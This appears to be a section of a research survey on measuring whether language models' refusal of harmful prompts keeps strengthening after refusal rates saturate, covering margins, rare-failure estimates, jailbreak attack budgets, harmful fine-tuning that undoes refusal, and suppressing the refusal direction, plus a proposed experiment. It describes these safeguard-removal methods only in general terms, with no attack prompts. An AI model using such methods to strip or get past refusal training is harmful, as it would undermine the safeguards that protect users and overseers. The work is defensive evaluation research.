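Checkpoint studies have mostly tracked attack success, over-refusal and internal drift, none of which directly measures whether a model's refusal of plain harmful prompts is still getting stronger. Six other measurements can keep changing after the refusal rate reaches 100%, but each can also change for reasons unrelated to stronger refusal. Researchers have tried most of them on safety-trained language models, though rarely on successive checkpoints after refusal rates reached 100%.

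### Scoring fixed answers

A researcher can estimate the refusal margin without sampling any answers. For each harmful prompt $x$, the researcher writes a set of refusals $R$ and a set of compliant answers $C$, and adds up the probabilities that the model gives them:

$$\hat{m}(x) = \ln\sum_{y \in R}\pi(y \mid x) - \ln\sum_{y \in C}\pi(y \mid x).$$

One pass through the model gives the probability of each token in an answer, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers get lower probabilities because they have more tokens, so a single value is hard to interpret. Researchers should instead compare checkpoints on the same prompts and answers. They should also repeat the calculation from several points inside a harmful answer, since safety training can mainly strengthen the opening of a refusal.

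The method needs the probabilities of specific tokens. Park and colleagues note that the short list of most probable tokens that many services return is not enough. When the refusal rate is at its ceiling, a compliant opening may be far too unlikely to appear on that list.

Park and colleagues make margins comparable between models by placing successful attacks on a scale that runs from typical harmful prompts to harmless prompts in the same format. A model at the ceiling supplies almost no successful attacks, so checkpoints need a different scale. One option is to take the gap between the average margins on harmful prompts and on harmless look-alikes, and divide it by the spread (standard deviation) within each group. In this invented example, the raw margin on harmful prompts rises from 8 to 12 nats in three different ways:

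| Checkpoint | Harmful prompts | Harmless look-alikes | Spread | Gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | −6 | 2 | 7 |
| All margins scaled up by half | 12 | −9 | 3 | 7 |
| Refusal broader | 12 | −2 | 2 | 7 |
| Groups better separated | 12 | −10 | 2 | 11 |

The model tells the two groups apart better than before only in the last row. In the third row it has moved closer to refusing everything, which a reader could not see from the raw margin on harmful prompts.

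Fixed answers can also go out of date. If a model starts explaining its refusals, the probability of the fixed refusals might fall from 20% to 2%, which would lower the estimated margin by 2.3 nats even if the model refused as reliably as before.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

A rare failure rate is what a large margin is supposed to produce, so another approach is to estimate that rate directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. With $k$ answers $y_i$ to a prompt $x$, the estimate is

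$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability for the answer, $q$ is the altered copy's, and $h$ is 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a model has only two possible harmful answers to a prompt, A with probability 0.00008 and B with probability 0.00002. The altered copy gives A 20% of the time and B 10% of the time. In 1,000 samples from the copy, A appears about 200 times with a weight of 0.0004 each, and B about 100 times with a weight of 0.0002 each. The weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the original model's total probability of a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to see one failure.

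The method goes wrong when the altered copy seldom produces one of the harmful answers. If the copy produced B only once in a million samples, most estimates would miss B. The rare estimate that included B would give it a weight of 20 and be about 200 times too high.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per prompt. The table gives the share of 313 harmful prompts, all without jailbreaks, that received at least one harmful answer.

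| Model | One answer, most probable tokens | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same refusal rate when they answer each prompt once, but their results differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 answers per prompt. OLMo's refusal rate is almost at the ceiling when it answers each prompt once, but with repeated sampling it eventually gave a harmful answer to nearly a fifth of the prompts.

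Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would report at least one false failure on 63% of prompts. But it flagged at least one answer on only 17.9% of OLMo's prompts, so mistakes could explain the Llama and Qwen results only if the judge was much less accurate on those models' answers.

Wording matters even more than the choice of model. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each prompt 25 times without trying to bypass refusal. For one prompt, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was $5 \times 10^{-12}$ with the original wording and 0.0015 with the worst rewording, a difference of about 19.5 nats. The lower figure is uncertain because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm a probability that small. Even so, a gain of 2 or 3 nats on one wording would be weak evidence of how the model handles the same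 request when it is worded differently.

Angell and colleagues used examples of harmful answers to build the altered copy, but a model at the ceiling may supply very few. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by adjusting the copy's weights with a graded signal of how close an answer comes to the event being estimated. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using events whose true probability they could establish separately, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy.

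Imprecise estimates still make checkpoints hard to compare. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude for events rarer than $10^{-7}$. That is about 2.8 nats, more than the 2.3 nats that ten times as much training would add under gradient descent. A researcher would have to average over many prompts or repeat the estimates to detect such a gain.

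### Rare inputs and estimates of zero

Failures can also be rare because few prompts cause them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this in transformers with one to four layers. They estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction on random inputs from a fixed distribution. The true probabilities, which they found by running the model on over 4 billion inputs, lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

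Importance sampling over inputs gave the best estimates. A much simpler method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest logit, then used the curve to calculate how often the chosen token would have the highest logit. This simpler method was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

That result is a reason not to estimate a failure rate from an average refusal margin. If margins average 10 nats with a standard deviation of 2, a normal distribution puts only about one prompt in 3.5 million below zero. But if one prompt in 1,000 has a margin of −1, that estimate is thousands of times too low.

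Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling over inputs often returns exactly zero for the rarest events, because the search finds no input that causes them. A failed search could therefore look like a large improvement from one checkpoint to the next. They propose reaching the event through a series of easier thresholds. For example, nine steps that each have a 10% chance of success, given the previous one, have a combined probability of $10^{-9}$.

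The best estimator also depends on which errors are penalized more. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with the loss $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Parulekar and Liu found that an older method that tends to overestimate could beat theirs under this loss. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, their method did better in two of three small models and nearly tied in the third. For finding out whether refusal has strengthened, an estimator with the same bias at every checkpoint would be more useful than one that errs toward overestimating.

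### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a few hundred or a thousand prompts to predict the worst failure among many more. They first estimated each prompt's failure probability $p$ and converted it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They then took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line,

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

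where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts such a line for the upper tails of many distributions. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, they set $S(\psi)$ to $1/n$ and solved for $\psi$.

The extrapolation can be illustrated with two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 harmful prompts, suppose the model fails on the tenth-worst prompt once in a million attempts and on the worst once in 10,000. These two rates represent the worst 1 in 100 and the worst 1 in 1,000 prompts. Between them, $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. On the fitted line, it shrinks by the same factor for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

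| Number of prompts | $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

With one answer per prompt, this model would almost certainly score 100% on the 1,000 prompts. A later checkpoint with measured values of 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million would probably score 100% too, but the forecast for 100,000 prompts would improve from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 2,400.

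The forecast is sensitive to a few extreme prompts. If the worst of the original 1,000 prompts had failed once in 1,000 attempts, the forecast for 100,000 would have been about 1 in 6. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution of scores.

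Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in different words. A smaller test used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time in 75% of cases. For a model whose refusal rate is at the ceiling, sampling would give an estimate of zero for nearly every prompt, so researchers would have to estimate the probabilities with importance sampling.

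The forecast also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it can show that chance failures have become rarer, but it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

### The cost of a first success

An attack budget measures that resistance as the attempts, hours or dollars an attacker spends before the first success. The evaluator has to search for new attacks on each checkpoint. In Lan and colleagues' adversarial training run, one checkpoint looked far safer against attacks built in advance than against new ones.

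The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares how long experts needed to jailbreak two systems released six months apart. They took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for biological misuse on one system, and over seven hours on the other. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) later reported that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That figure concerns a different kind of misuse, so it doesn't show that safeguards have become weaker.

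The roughly 40-fold difference between the two systems doesn't measure refusal training alone. AISI attributes progress of this kind to safety training and several other layers of protection, including monitors that check conversations as they happen. To isolate the effect of refusal training, an evaluator would have to switch the other layers off or keep them identical for every checkpoint.

Luck strongly affects the time to a first success. If an attacker has the same chance of success in every minute, the times for two searches against equally strong models will differ by a factor of three or more half the time, and by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. One search per checkpoint is therefore nearly useless for detecting small gains. Human experts also learn as they go, so they should attack the checkpoints in random order without knowing which is which.

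The measured cost of an attack can also reach a ceiling. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes tests that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran on four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their cost is known only to exceed $14,200.

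Part of that search automatically assembled 1,000 random attacks per model. It found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok, 18 for Gemini, and none for the other two models. If the attacks are independent, finding none in 1,000 rules out only success rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Those two models could still differ widely from each other, as can two models that both refuse 300 out of 300 prompts.

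### How much fine-tuning undoes refusal

The undoing dose is the amount of later fine-tuning that brings refusal down to a chosen level. If $F(d)$ is the refusal rate after $d$ steps on a standard dataset, the dose that halves refusal is

$$D_{1/2} = \min\{d : F(d) \le F(0)/2\}.$$

To compare checkpoints, a researcher fine-tunes a copy of each one on the same examples, in the same order and with the same settings, and tests refusal at regular intervals. If refusal is 62% after 60 steps and 35% after 80, linear interpolation gives a halving dose, the point where refusal reaches 50%, of about 69 steps. A later checkpoint with a halving dose of 138 steps would take twice as much fine-tuning to reach 50%.

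To measure the dose of fine-tuning that halves refusal, the researcher needs settings mild enough that refusal doesn't collapse before the first test, as it did in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but strong enough that it eventually falls by half. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained-in refusal from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Even a large relative increase in the dose might therefore add little cost for a determined attacker.

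Larger weights can also increase the dose of fine-tuning needed to undo refusal. If late training has made the weights larger without changing how the model behaves, a fine-tuning step of fixed size changes them proportionally less, and undoing refusal may take longer. Repeating the test at several learning rates would help reveal this. The researcher should also measure general ability, because a model that starts producing gibberish no longer refuses but isn't giving harmful help either.

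The dose also depends on how similar the fine-tuning data is to the safety data, so using one standard dataset may favour some checkpoints. Checkpoints could even rank differently on a harmless dataset than on a harmful one, because extra margin may protect refusal better against harmless fine-tuning than against harmful fine-tuning.

### Suppressing the refusal direction

A researcher can also test refusal by suppressing the refusal direction in the model's internal activity while it runs. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, scale this direction to length 1 and remove it from the activity $x$ by subtracting $(x \cdot r)r$, where $r$ is the direction. To measure strength, the researcher can remove only a fraction $\lambda$ of it,

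$$x' = x - \lambda(x \cdot r)r,$$

and raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 until the refusal rate falls by half. If this happens at 0.7 in one checkpoint and at 0.4 in an earlier one, the later checkpoint tolerates more suppression.

A fair control for removing the model's activity along the refusal direction is to subtract a random vector of the same length. Removing the activity along a random direction is usually too small a change. In a model whose activity at each layer consists of 4,096 numbers, that component is typically only about 1/64 as long as the full activity vector, so removing it would hardly affect anything. If subtracting the equally long random vector reduces refusal as much as removing the refusal component does, the reduction reflects general damage rather than anything specific to refusal.

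The fraction $\lambda$ is easier to compare between checkpoints than an absolute strength. Joad and colleagues added a refusal direction to make models refuse more, using a strength of 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. Such a large difference can come just from the scale of a model's activations, which might also change during training.

A model can withstand this test because it refuses in more than one way. Joad and colleagues found separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of some other kinds. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 suppressed refusal much more widely. So if $\lambda$ rises during training, refusal may have spread to directions that the measurement doesn't cover. The added resistance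 to removing one direction would be real, but it might not extend to removing several.

The researcher also has to estimate the direction again at each checkpoint, because an old one may no longer control refusal. Even a new estimate can be misleading. Late in Lan and colleagues' run, removing the best candidate direction made the model refuse more.

### Probes that reach their own ceiling

A harmfulness probe tests whether a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. A simple probe scores each prompt by how far the activity it produces lies along the line from the average for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. Researchers often summarise the results with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

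In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace applied such probes to 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the final chat model. On new prompts from the same datasets, the AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, some of which came from when the model had learned almost nothing. They attribute this to vocabulary, since the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and individual words were enough to tell them apart.

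When a language model reworded the test prompts to avoid the original vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It rose during training, with several sharp jumps, and was high after safety training. The reworded test could therefore show changes that the original missed, although other differences between the datasets may still have inflated the scores.

Even with well-matched prompts, the AUROC approaches its maximum of 1 as the two groups' scores move apart. If the scores in each group follow a normal curve, an average gap of two standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.92, four gives 0.998 and six gives 0.99999. Reporting the gap itself would avoid this ceiling. But a better probe score would mean that the model's activity distinguishes harmful prompts more clearly, and a model can recognise harm without refusing.

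### Internal profiles of different training methods

Researchers can examine which parts of a model produce its refusals, rather than reducing internal activity to one score. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models with SFT, SFT on answers that reason about safety first, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which learns from pairs of answers. They measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer, relative to the average size of the activity there.

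In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this length peaked in layers in the twenties after SFT or ORPO, then declined in later layers. After reasoning-based training, it rose gradually through the network. In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and after ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning-based training.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone are not enough to judge safety training, but behaviour also differed between the methods. The table gives the jailbreak success rate, followed by the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts.

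| Model | SFT | Reasoning-based SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Qwen after the two kinds of SFT is the best example of a difference that attack success rates don't show. The two versions' success rates are within the margin of error, but their internal profiles differ clearly. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts also differ, by 38 points, so a fuller test of behaviour would still have distinguished them. Only Gemma after ORPO was near the ceiling on these jailbreaks, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the methods differ once refusal has saturated. ORPO also used a different set of training examples because it needed pairs.

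The profiles don't rank the methods by strength either. SFT and ORPO produced similar refusal directions, but jailbreaks succeeded about half as often after ORPO as after SFT in Llama and Qwen, and less than a tenth as often in Gemma.

To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on refusal. If $m_{\text{harmful}}$ and $m_{\text{harmless}}$ are the refusal margins on two matched prompts, and $m_j$ is the margin on the harmless one after copying component $j$ from the harmful run, a common measure of the component's effect is

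$$E_j = \frac{m_j - m_{\text{harmless}}}{m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

In Llama after SFT, the largest effect came from an attention head, which moves information between tokens. This head worked against refusal (−0.33). After reasoning-based training, the largest effect came from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. This block supported refusal (0.90).

Each effect $E_j$ is a share of the total, so it would stay the same if training doubled every margin. Refusal could therefore become much stronger without changing the profile. A changed profile doesn't establish that refusal became stronger either, as with the shifting refusal circuits in Llama-3-8B.

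### The six measurements compared

The costs below are for one checkpoint and are relative to each other.

| Measurement | Cost | Access needed | Can it saturate? | Sense of "stronger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal margin | Low | Probabilities of chosen tokens | Rarely, through rounding or weight decay | Larger margin |
| Rare-failure estimate | Medium to high | Usually the weights | Yes, at zero if the search finds no failures | Larger margin, as rarer chance failures |
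| Attack budget | High, with repeated searches | Ordinary use of the model | Yes, when the budget runs out | Resistance to altered prompts |
| Undoing dose | Medium to high | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Yes, if refusal collapses before the first test or never halves | Resistance to later fine-tuning |
| Suppressing the refusal direction | Low to medium | Weights and internal activity | Yes, if refusal survives full removal | Resistance to internal changes |
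| Probes and circuits | Low for probes, higher for circuits | Weights and internal activity | Yes for a probe's AUROC; circuit profiles have no scale of strength | None directly |

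## An experiment that could separate the four views

In the checkpoint studies so far, either the training was short or the refusal data came with other training that changed the model in other ways. The proposed experiment would keep training a model on the same data long after it reaches the refusal ceiling, with controls for the main alternative explanations. Researchers have already used most of its methods separately.

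### The training runs

OLMo 3 7B would suit the experiment because a version from before safety training is public. Researchers would first give the model a short round of SFT so that it refuses about 70% of harmful prompts, because GRPO, a group-based reinforcement learning method, cannot start if the model never refuses. They would then train separate copies with SFT, DPO or GRPO, using the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts for each. Some of the harmless prompts should resemble harmful ones, because refusal training without such examples can broaden refusal long before the measured refusal rate reaches its ceiling.

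Let $T$ be the number of steps a method needs to reach the ceiling, defined as at most one failure on 1,000 new harmful prompts, twice in a row. This rule is stricter than using the first perfect score, which frequent testing would soon produce by luck. A model that refuses with probability 0.995 scores 300 out of 300 about 22% of the time. Researchers would save the checkpoint at $T$ and continue training to $2T$, $4T$, $8T$ and $16T$.

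Some common training settings could themselves stop or prolong learning. The learning rate should stay constant, because one that falls to zero would stop any method from learning. DPO should keep the same reference model throughout, since a new one would restore the training signal to full strength. Zhao and colleagues trained in bfloat16, but here the loss needs at least 32-bit arithmetic so that rounding doesn't remove the remaining signal. GRPO should run without an entropy bonus, except in one extra run to test whether the bonus keeps learning going.

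### What each control rules out

The main continuation repeats the same prompts without weight decay. Three others start from the same checkpoint and run for the same number of steps. With three methods and five random seeds, that makes 60 continuations.

One control trains on the harmless data alone. Changes that also appear in this run come from training in general rather than from the refusals. Both runs should process their data the same way. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, did this by leaving safety examples in each batch but ignoring their loss. Average attack success differed by at most 3.3 points from an ordinary run that used different batching and about 9% fewer updates.

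Refusal will probably weaken in the harmless-only run. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data for 20 epochs in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Attacks on the model succeeded 1.5% of the time before fine-tuning, 14.5% after fine-tuning on maths problems and 45.0% after fine-tuning on database queries. If refusal falls in the harmless-only run but holds steady in the main run, the refusal examples are still offsetting the damage, so a flat line in the main run would not mean that learning had stopped.

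Another control replaces the repeated harmful prompts with new ones from the same categories. If resistance improves only in this run, the cause is probably wider coverage rather than longer training. The repeated prompts could also do better. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), repeated examples gave better results on reasoning tests than new ones in every setting, at equal numbers of updates. But in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), accuracy on mathematics peaked at around 50 passes through the data and then fell sharply. If a model reaches the refusal ceiling after three passes, $16T$ is 48 passes, so every checkpoint also needs a test of general ability.

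The last continuation adds weight decay to the main run, to test for scaling and delayed reorganisation. The decay should pull each weight towards its value before safety training, by 0.03% of the difference per step. Over 15,000 steps, this would remove about 99% of any change that no longer reduced the loss. Decay towards zero would do almost nothing at the strength used in ordinary fine-tuning, and stronger decay would erase what the model learned in pretraining. The pull should limit late growth in the margin if that growth is mostly scaling, and should make reorganisation happen sooner if it depends on removing an older solution.

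The model can become more prone to refuse in any of these runs, so researchers should compare checkpoints at the same over-refusal rate, such as when each refuses 5% of harmless look-alikes. They could test each checkpoint with several system prompts, from permissive to cautious, and plot attack success against over-refusal. They could then compare attack success rates at 5% over-refusal, as long as the system prompts can bring every checkpoint to that level.

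Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results show why this comparison matters. They fine-tuned models on three other tasks and mixed in safety data containing only harmful prompts that the original model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered. The attack success rate against Mistral-7B fell from 52.1% to 1.0%, but the model's refusal rate on difficult harmless prompts rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. For Llama-3-8B, attack success fell from 5.8% to 1.2%, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

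Training on prompts that a model already refuses can therefore make it refuse much more broadly. This is some of the closest evidence for that view, but it isn't a clean test of training past the ceiling. The written refusals came from a public dataset, so the model could still learn their wording, and it might not refuse a prompt every time just because it refused it once.

### How much the margin should grow

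Suppose a model reaches the ceiling after 1,000 steps, with a refusal probability of 0.999 and therefore a margin of 6.9 nats. If the margin grows with the logarithm of training time, each doubling adds $\ln 2$, or 0.7 nats, and training to $16T$ adds $\ln 16$, or 2.8 nats. Adam with a constant learning rate and its usual settings would instead add about 0.0005 nats per step, according to the theory for simpler networks.

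| Total training | Nats added, logarithmic growth | Nats added, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| $2T$ | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| $4T$ | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| $8T$ | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| $16T$ | 2.8 | 7.5 |

The two predictions are nearly the same at $4T$, so a shorter experiment might not distinguish them.

The figure of 2.8 nats is based on the assumption that growth is already logarithmic when the model reaches the ceiling. If faster early learning brought the margin to 6.9 nats in only 100 steps, and each later step added 1 to $e^m$ as in the earlier one-example case, the next 1,500 steps would raise $e^m$ from about 1,000 to 2,500, increasing the margin by only 0.9 nats.

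A gain of 2.8 nats would make chance failures about 16 times rarer, so an attacker who resubmitted the same prompt would need about 16 times as many attempts. If each step of later fine-tuning removed the same number of nats, the dose of fine-tuning needed to undo refusal would rise by about 40%, from 6.9 to 9.7 units.

### What each view predicts

| View | Raw margin | Normalised margin | Attack budget | Undoing dose | Over-refusal |
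|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin keeps growing | Rises steadily, by about 2.8 nats if growth is logarithmic | Rises slowly | Rises gradually | Rises by up to about 40% with logarithmic growth | Steady or lower |
| Delayed reorganisation | May change little beforehand | Probably jumps late | Jumps late | May jump late | Steady or lower |
| Learning stops | Flat, first in reinforcement learning | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat |
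| Refusal gets broader | May rise on harmful and harmless prompts | Flat or lower | Rises, but not at fixed over-refusal | May rise, but not at fixed over-refusal | Rises |

Here the normalised margin is the gap between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, relative to the spread. The raw margin alone separates the views poorly because it can rise under three of the four. If it rose by 2.8 nats while the normalised margin, attack budget and undoing dose stayed the same, scaling would be the likely explanation. The results may also support different views for different training methods, since the margin could keep rising slowly with SFT but stay level with GRPO.

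For GRPO, researchers should record how many groups contain both refusals and harmful answers. If the margin is flat and almost no groups are mixed, training has run out of signal. If the margin is flat but mixed groups are common, something else must be stopping it from growing.

A late jump can also be misleading, because ordinary logarithmic growth in the margin could produce a large fall in attack success without any reorganisation. Suppose an attack lowers a prompt's margin by 8 nats. It succeeds 75% of the time if the margin starts at 6.9 nats, but only 15% of the time if it starts at 9.7 nats. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that how abrupt grokking looks can depend on the metric. Researchers should therefore look for a jump in the log-odds of attack success across several seeds, not only in the percentage.

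### Seeds and repeated tests

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a useful design for this comparison, with five seeds and the same data for every training method within each seed. Differences between methods therefore don't come from the choice of examples. Here, the four continuations of each method would start from the same checkpoint within each seed, which would allow the same kind of paired comparison.

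If the gain in margin varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 nat, five seeds would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.2 nats, and three would give about ±2.5. Five seeds would be enough to clearly detect a gain of 2.8 nats, but not the 0.7-nat gain from a single doubling.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, reports that harmfulness scores varied, often substantially, with the random seed and sampling temperature. The experiment should therefore test every checkpoint several times at the same temperature. With 400 prompts and an attack success rate of 5%, the margin of error from the choice of prompts alone is about ±2 percentage points.

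The method of counting refusals also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tracks harmless fine-tuning for up to 1,000 steps, much like the harmless-only control, but its attack success rate counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The five-seed study uses a judge model instead, because phrase matching misses more refusals in some fine-tuned models than in others. Over a long run, the wording of a model's refusals could change, and phrase matching could then make refusal appear to weaken when it hasn't.

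The average attack success rate can also hide failures of refusal when most attacks are unsuccessful. If 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful requests produce 100 successes, the average is 1% whether those successes all came from one request or were spread across all 100. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) therefore also reports the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. The experiment should report this share alongside the attack budget at every checkpoint.

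### Measuring the undoing dose reliably

Harmful fine-tuning works so quickly that tests after each epoch would miss the difference between checkpoints. In Zhang, Ma and colleagues' experiments, five epochs on 100 harmful examples brought attack success above 95% in all three models they tested. Researchers should use a low learning rate and test every few steps. If refusal halves after 100 steps at $T$, a 40% gain would mean that it halves after 140 steps at $16T$, and that difference is easy to measure.

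For each checkpoint, researchers should repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds and settings, and report the smallest undoing dose as well as the average. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran tests of two defences against fine-tuning in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. One defence was meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge, and the model's score on a test of that knowledge had fallen to about 25%, the level of guessing. When they repeated three published attacks with five seeds each, every attack brought the score above 60% at least once. A longer warm-up and a gradually falling learning rate made success more consistent.

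Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tested models every 100 steps during fine-tuning and found that safety can also recover temporarily. Researchers should therefore record the dose only after refusal has stayed below half for two consecutive tests. Dahlgren and Muhamed also multiply a safety score by a capability score, so a model doesn't look durable just because it has stopped working.

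A larger dose may only mean that the model has become harder to change in general. To check this, researchers could also teach each checkpoint an unrelated harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a particular word, and measure how many steps that takes. If learning the habit also takes 40% more steps, the extra resistance isn't specific to refusal.

The new behaviour must be similarly difficult, because resistance can depend on the direction of change. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) found that instructions to moderate medical claims more permissively changed 69.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's conflicting decisions, while instructions to be stricter changed only 10.2%. In one of the paper's fine-tuning tests, a shortage of examples left the data heavily skewed towards removing claims, which may explain why training towards permissiveness worked badly. The datasets for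 measuring the dose therefore need checking for balance before any comparison.

Running all these tests on every checkpoint would take a lot of compute. Lan and colleagues took measurements that needed little compute throughout training and ran the more demanding ones on only a few checkpoints. In this experiment, researchers could similarly track margins and over-refusal continuously, search for new attacks at each doubling, and run the fine-tuning tests first on the checkpoints at $T$ and $16T$.

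### When to stop

Validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. In the experiments from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), relying on it would have meant stopping after about two epochs, although a judge model rated the answers after eight epochs as equally good or better. Researchers should fix the stopping point in advance so that they don't stop as soon as a curve supports their preferred view.

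Stopping at $16T$ is a compromise. It would have captured most of the late improvement in Wang and colleagues' run on the sail problem, but it would be far too early for the slowest arithmetic networks. If $T$ is 1,000 steps, it would also be soon after Humayun and colleagues' image network began to resist attack, and long before the network became almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones.

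No run can rule out a jump after it ends. A flat result at $16T$ would only show that reorganisation doesn't happen within that much training under those settings. To test for a much later jump without extending all 60 continuations, researchers could extend one smaller model to $256T$, where logarithmic growth would add 5.5 nats in total.

### From small models to frontier models

Results from a 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for much larger ones. Dahlgren and Muhamed found no apparent relationship between size and resistance to harmful fine-tuning across eleven models. In the Qwen3 family, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.334 on their combined measure, higher than both the 0.6-billion (0.277) and 4-billion (0.284) models. But none of the eleven had more than 8 billion parameters, and the safety score measured dangerous biological knowledge rather than refusal.

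Repeating the main run at 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters would at least show a trend with model size. If growth is logarithmic, it should add about 2.8 nats by $16T$ at every size. In larger models, delayed reorganisation might happen sooner, or pretraining might already have completed it, in which case no jump would appear.

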